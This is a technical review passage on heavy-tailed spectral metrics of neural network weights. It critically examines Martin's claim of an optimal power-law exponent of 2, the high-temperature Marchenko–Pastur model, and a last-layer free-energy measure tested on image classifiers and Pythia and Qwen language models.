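Martin repeated the comparison on 30 digit classifiers, using six learning rates and five random seeds. The logarithm condition kept more eigenvalues than the power-law fit in all 57 hidden layers with an alpha of 2 or more, and fewer in the three layers below 2. At the highest learning rate, the first layer's alpha averaged 2.004 and the two counts differed by at most 13, in tails of roughly 160 eigenvalues. In one network trained at another rate, the counts differed by 83.

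The close match at the highest learning rate depends on the normalisation. In those five layers, the tail's geometric mean is within about 5% of the mean eigenvalue on average. Dividing the eigenvalues by their number, 300, instead of by their mean puts the average logarithm 4.2 away from zero. Martin writes that the reason for the match is an open question.

The logarithm condition does not select an alpha of 2 by itself. In a power-law tail, the average log ratio to the cutoff is 1/(alpha − 1), so the two cutoffs agree whenever

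$$\lambda_{\min} = \bar\lambda\, e^{-1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where λ̄ is the mean of the whole spectrum. The fitted cutoff has to be 0.37 times the mean at an alpha of 2 and 0.61 times the mean at an alpha of 3. Either is possible. Both cutoffs also come from the same eigenvalues, so their agreement supports the theory's internal consistency more than its claim about accuracy.

The quality formula also has no peak at an alpha of 2. Martin keeps only its first term, which makes a layer's quality equal to the mean of its retained eigenvalues. For an exact power law that satisfies the logarithm condition, this mean is 1.21 at an alpha of 3 and 1.54 at 2.5, and it grows without limit as alpha approaches 2. A quantity meant to approximate accuracy should not exceed 1, and it should fall once a layer overfits. Stopping at 2 therefore needs a separate argument.

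### Martin's arguments for an optimum at 2

Martin offers two related arguments in the November 2026 paper. One concerns the mean of a power-law tail:

$$\int_{\lambda_{\min}}^{\infty} \lambda\,p(\lambda)\,d\lambda = \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha-2}\,\lambda_{\min} \qquad (\alpha > 2).$$

The integrand for the mean falls as lambda to the power 1 − alpha. At an alpha of 2, it falls as 1/lambda, so the integral grows logarithmically without limit. The integral grows faster for smaller alphas, so the mean is infinite at any alpha of 2 or below. A real layer's largest eigenvalue is finite, so its mean is also finite, but the mean depends heavily on that eigenvalue.

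The other argument asks which part of the tail contributes most to the sum of the eigenvalues. Martin calls the average of the retained eigenvalues the spectral energy. If the density is C times lambda to the power −alpha, a band from L to bL contributes

$$\int_{L}^{bL} \lambda\, C\lambda^{-\alpha}\,d\lambda = C\,\frac{b^{2-\alpha}-1}{2-\alpha}\;L^{2-\alpha}.$$

When alpha is 2, the contribution is C ln b, which doesn't depend on L, so each tenfold band carries the same energy. Higher bands carry less energy when alpha is above 2 and more when it is below 2.

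| Alpha | Tail mean, largest eigenvalue 100 times the cutoff | Tail mean, largest 1,000 times the cutoff | Energy of each tenfold band relative to the one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.0 | 31.6 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 4.65 | 6.91 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.70 | 2.91 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.10 |

(The means are multiples of the cutoff, for a power law that stops at the largest eigenvalue.)

These calculations are correct, but they hold for any power law, including one that describes incomes or city sizes. Martin connects them to learning by an analogy with disordered materials. Physicists call a property of such a material self-averaging if its relative variation between samples vanishes as the samples get larger. Some properties of a disordered magnet stop self-averaging at its critical point. Martin proposes that a layer with an alpha below 2 behaves similarly, so that its spectral energy reflects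 the peculiarities of one training sample and the network overfits.

But the calculation takes its mean over eigenvalues within one layer, whereas self-averaging concerns variation across networks trained on different samples. Martin does not report an experiment that could connect the two, such as training many networks of increasing width and checking whether the relative variation in spectral energy shrinks.

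The proposed test for self-averaging also uses the variance, which is infinite for independent draws from a power law when alpha is 3 or less. Averages still converge if alpha is above 2, but slowly. *SETOL* gives infinite variance below an alpha of 2 as the reason 2 is critical, which confuses the variance with the mean. The later paper correctly puts the boundary at 2 for the mean and 3 for the variance.

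The energy argument gives an alpha of 2 because it adds eigenvalues. As Martin acknowledges, scale invariance alone does not imply this value, because every power law keeps its form when rescaled. Adding the squares of the eigenvalues would give equal bands at an alpha of 3, and adding singular values would give them at 1.5. Martin chooses the eigenvalues because they are the leading term in the SETOL formula, but the next term contains their squares.

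Martin took the five first layers with an average alpha of 2.004 and divided each tail into four bands of equal width on a logarithmic axis. The measured energies were also uneven, at 0.79, 0.64, 0.76 and 1.80 relative to an average of 1. The excess in the top band could come from the small number of large eigenvalues or from a tail that isn't an exact power law.

Martin extends the energy argument to whole networks by averaging alpha over the layers. Two layers with alphas of 1.5 and 2.5 average 2, although by the layer-wise rule the first is overfit and the second has not reached the optimum. An average of 2 is a good sign only if the individual alphas are also close to 2.

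### Heavy spectra without heavy-tailed entries

The high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur model addresses an earlier step, which is how training produces a heavy-tailed spectrum when the individual weights are not heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson and colleagues find two common explanations insufficient. Random multiplicative updates can produce power laws, but they would make the individual weights heavy-tailed too. Power-law correlations in the data could produce the tail directly, but then different architectures trained on the same data should have similar exponents, and they don't.

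Hodgkinson and colleagues treat training as a compromise between lowering the loss and staying close to the initial distribution of the weights. A temperature parameter sets the balance, with lower temperatures letting training move further from that distribution. They derive the spectrum from the probability distribution that this compromise produces for the matrices inside the trained network.

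The key step concerns the repulsion between eigenvalues. In an ordinary random matrix, it comes from a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair in their joint density. The new model raises this factor to the power κ/M, where M is the number of eigenvalues and κ is a constant. As κ grows, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. Hodgkinson and colleagues argue that structure in a trained matrix lowers κ and makes the tail heavier, whatever the distribution of the entries. (The "high temperature" in the name refers to the weak repulsion, not to the training temperature.)

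Wilson and colleagues give the density far out in the tail. In terms of the aspect ratio Q, it is

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{\kappa(Q+1)/2\,-\,1}\; e^{-\beta\lambda},$$

where β sets the scale of the spectrum. The exponential factor eventually dominates, so the tail has no fixed exponent. On logarithmic axes it keeps getting steeper, and far enough out, doubling lambda roughly doubles the local slope. A pure power-law fit would therefore return an alpha that rises with the cutoff.

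The power of lambda in this formula is always greater than −1, whereas alphas of 2 to 6 correspond to powers of −2 to −6. If the model is right, the far tail is steep because of the exponential factor, and the fitted alpha is only the curve's average slope over the fitted range. This would help to explain why truncated fits did better for language models and why Thamm and colleagues rejected the power law in most of their layers. It would also remove the boundary at 2 from Martin's argument, because the model's mean is finite for all parameter values.

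The model's weak repulsion is hard to reconcile with the even spacing that Thamm and colleagues found in trained layers. In a matrix with 1,000 eigenvalues and a κ of 10, the repulsion factor is raised to the power 0.01 instead of the usual 1, so neighbouring eigenvalues should be spaced almost like independent draws. The model may describe a spectrum's overall shape well without being right about how it arises. Wilson and colleagues note that it also doesn't cover the bulk-plus-spikes spectra of older networks.

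### The free energy of the last layer

Wilson and colleagues, including Hodgkinson and Mahoney, then tried to connect the spectrum to model quality through Bayesian statistics. They split a network into its last layer and the features, the numbers that enter that layer. The marginal likelihood of the features is the probability of the training targets given those features, averaged over all possible last-layer weights. Good features make the targets likely for many choices of weights. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better.

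Calculating it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues assume that the last layer fits the training targets exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so. The terms that involve the data then become constants shared by all models trained on the same data, and the remainder depends only on the last layer's weights:

$$F = \frac{g}{2m}\,\mathrm{Tr}(W^TW) - \frac{1}{2m}\ln\det(W^TW) + \frac12\ln\frac{2\pi}{g}.$$

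Here m is the number of outputs, and g (lambda in the paper) measures how strongly the prior favours small weights. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, so the first term penalises large weights. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the eigenvalues' logarithms, so the second term penalises very small eigenvalues. For layers with more outputs than features, as in most language models, a similar formula uses WWᵀ.

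Setting g to the value that minimises F simplifies the formula to

$$F = \text{constant} + \frac12\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}.$$

This measure is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal and rises as they spread out. Unlike alpha, it uses the whole spectrum and needs no cutoff.

The assumptions fit some of the tested models poorly. Wilson and colleagues derive the formula for regression with squared error but apply it to classifiers and language models. They point out that large language models often do not fit their training data exactly, which contradicts the assumption that lets them drop the data.

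### Tests on released models

Wilson and colleagues compared the free energy with the accuracy of released models and found rank correlations of −0.71 for image classifiers from the torchvision library, −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. All three correlations have the predicted sign. With only six models, however, a random ordering would give a correlation at least as negative about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% of the time for Qwen3.5. The models also range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters in Pythia and from 2 billion to 397 billion in Qwen3.5, so sorting them by size would probably predict accuracy better.

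The torchvision figure leaves out vision transformers and models that apply dropout just before the last layer, because the free energy didn't work for either group. Including those groups and the older models from the 2021 meta-analysis gives a more mixed picture. The table shows rank correlations with ImageNet accuracy, which should be negative for every score:

| Image classifiers | Free energy | Weighted alpha | Average alpha | Total squared size of the weights |
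|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older ResNet, VGG and DenseNet models | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 | −0.88 |
| Current models, without the two excluded groups | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Models with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

The free energy fails on the older models because of VGG, which uses dropout before its last layer. Among the older ResNets and DenseNets, the free energy's correlations are −0.90 and −0.80. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the last layer. They also suggest that splitting a network into features and a last layer is too crude for vision transformers.

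The results are worse for alpha. Weighted alpha ranks the older models well but has the wrong sign for the current ones, even though it uses every layer and the free energy uses only the last. Average alpha has the wrong sign in three of the four groups. Wilson and colleagues speculate that newer training recipes have over-regularised the weights. Mahoney is a founder of HT-SR, so this is not an unfavourable test chosen by critics. But the table pools different architectures, and HT-SR includes no strong claim about such comparisons.

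### Free energy during training

Wilson and colleagues also tracked the free energy during training. In ResNet50, trained on small colour images for 200 epochs, its correlations with the test loss were 0.93 and 0.98. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, they were 0.99 and 0.97.

The vision result is much weaker than it looks because Wilson and colleagues chose g using the checkpoint with the lowest test error. When they instead calculated g from the weights at each checkpoint, the correlation for the vision models was very poor. A metric cannot be used to decide when to stop training if its main parameter has to be set from the test error, and they list this as a limitation.

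The choice of g also makes part of the result circular. Under the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur model with κ fixed, the free energy is lowest at a particular value of h, the ratio κ/β. Wilson and colleagues report that the vision models' test error is lowest when h reaches this optimum. But they set g to one over the mean eigenvalue at the best checkpoint, and putting that value into their formula makes the optimum equal to h at that checkpoint, whatever the network has learned.

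In the vision models, κ stayed roughly constant while h fell past its supposed optimum, but in the Pythia language models, h reached its optimum early and κ then increased as the test loss fell. Both ways of setting g work for Pythia, so this result avoids the circularity. It is still only a correlation between two quantities that change steadily during training, and such correlations are easy to find.

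Results from deeper layers differed between models. In ResNet50, every layer's free energy correlated above 0.9 with the test loss. In Pythia-12B, most of the attention matrices that Wilson and colleagues examined had strong correlations in the wrong direction.

In another test, they randomly shuffled the training labels, so that a ResNet18 could only memorise them. The high-temperature model still fitted the spectrum of the layer they examined very well. Once the network had memorised the labels, the free energy tracked its test loss with a correlation of 0.82, again with g set afterwards. But it could not distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. A good fit to the model is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything useful.

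### One best value or many

Martin and Wilson et al. both conclude that too heavy a tail can harm a network, but they define "too heavy" differently. Martin means that alpha is below 2, whatever the scale of the weights, while Wilson et al. mean that h is above its optimum. In their model, h is proportional to the mean eigenvalue minus the smallest eigenvalue. With κ fixed, changing h mostly rescales the whole spectrum, and rescaling does not change alpha. Their account of overfitting in vision models is therefore closer to a claim about the size of the weights than about the shape of the tail.

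They also differ on whether the best value is universal. Martin proposes an alpha of 2 for every well-trained layer, regardless of architecture or data. If the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the optimum of Wilson and colleagues is

$$h^* = \frac{2}{gQ},$$

which depends on the shape of the matrix and on g, and so varies between models. They note that a rescaled version of h has an optimum of 2, which they connect to the moderately heavy-tailed class in HT-SR. With a slightly different rescaling, the same paper gets an optimum of 1, so the agreement with HT-SR on the number 2 means little.

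The results for language models even count against a link between heavier tails and quality. In the high-temperature model, the variance of the eigenvalues (measured from the smallest) divided by the square of their mean is (1 + 2/κ)/Q. For Q = 2, this falls from 1.5 at κ = 1 to 0.6 at κ = 10. Because κ rose during Pythia's training, the last layer's spectrum became more even as the model improved. If κ could grow without limit, the free energy would be lowest for a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, the shape random weights produce. Wilson and colleagues reply that random weights generally can't fit a complex training set, so training can approach this shape but not reach it.

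The two approaches can disagree about the toy layer. Doubling its largest eigenvalue from 12 to 24, with the cutoff still at 1.8, lowers alpha from 2.32 to 2.21, which is closer to the supposed optimum and so an improvement under HT-SR. The same change spreads the eigenvalues out and raises the variable part of the free energy from 0.10 to 0.18, which is a deterioration under the free-energy approach.
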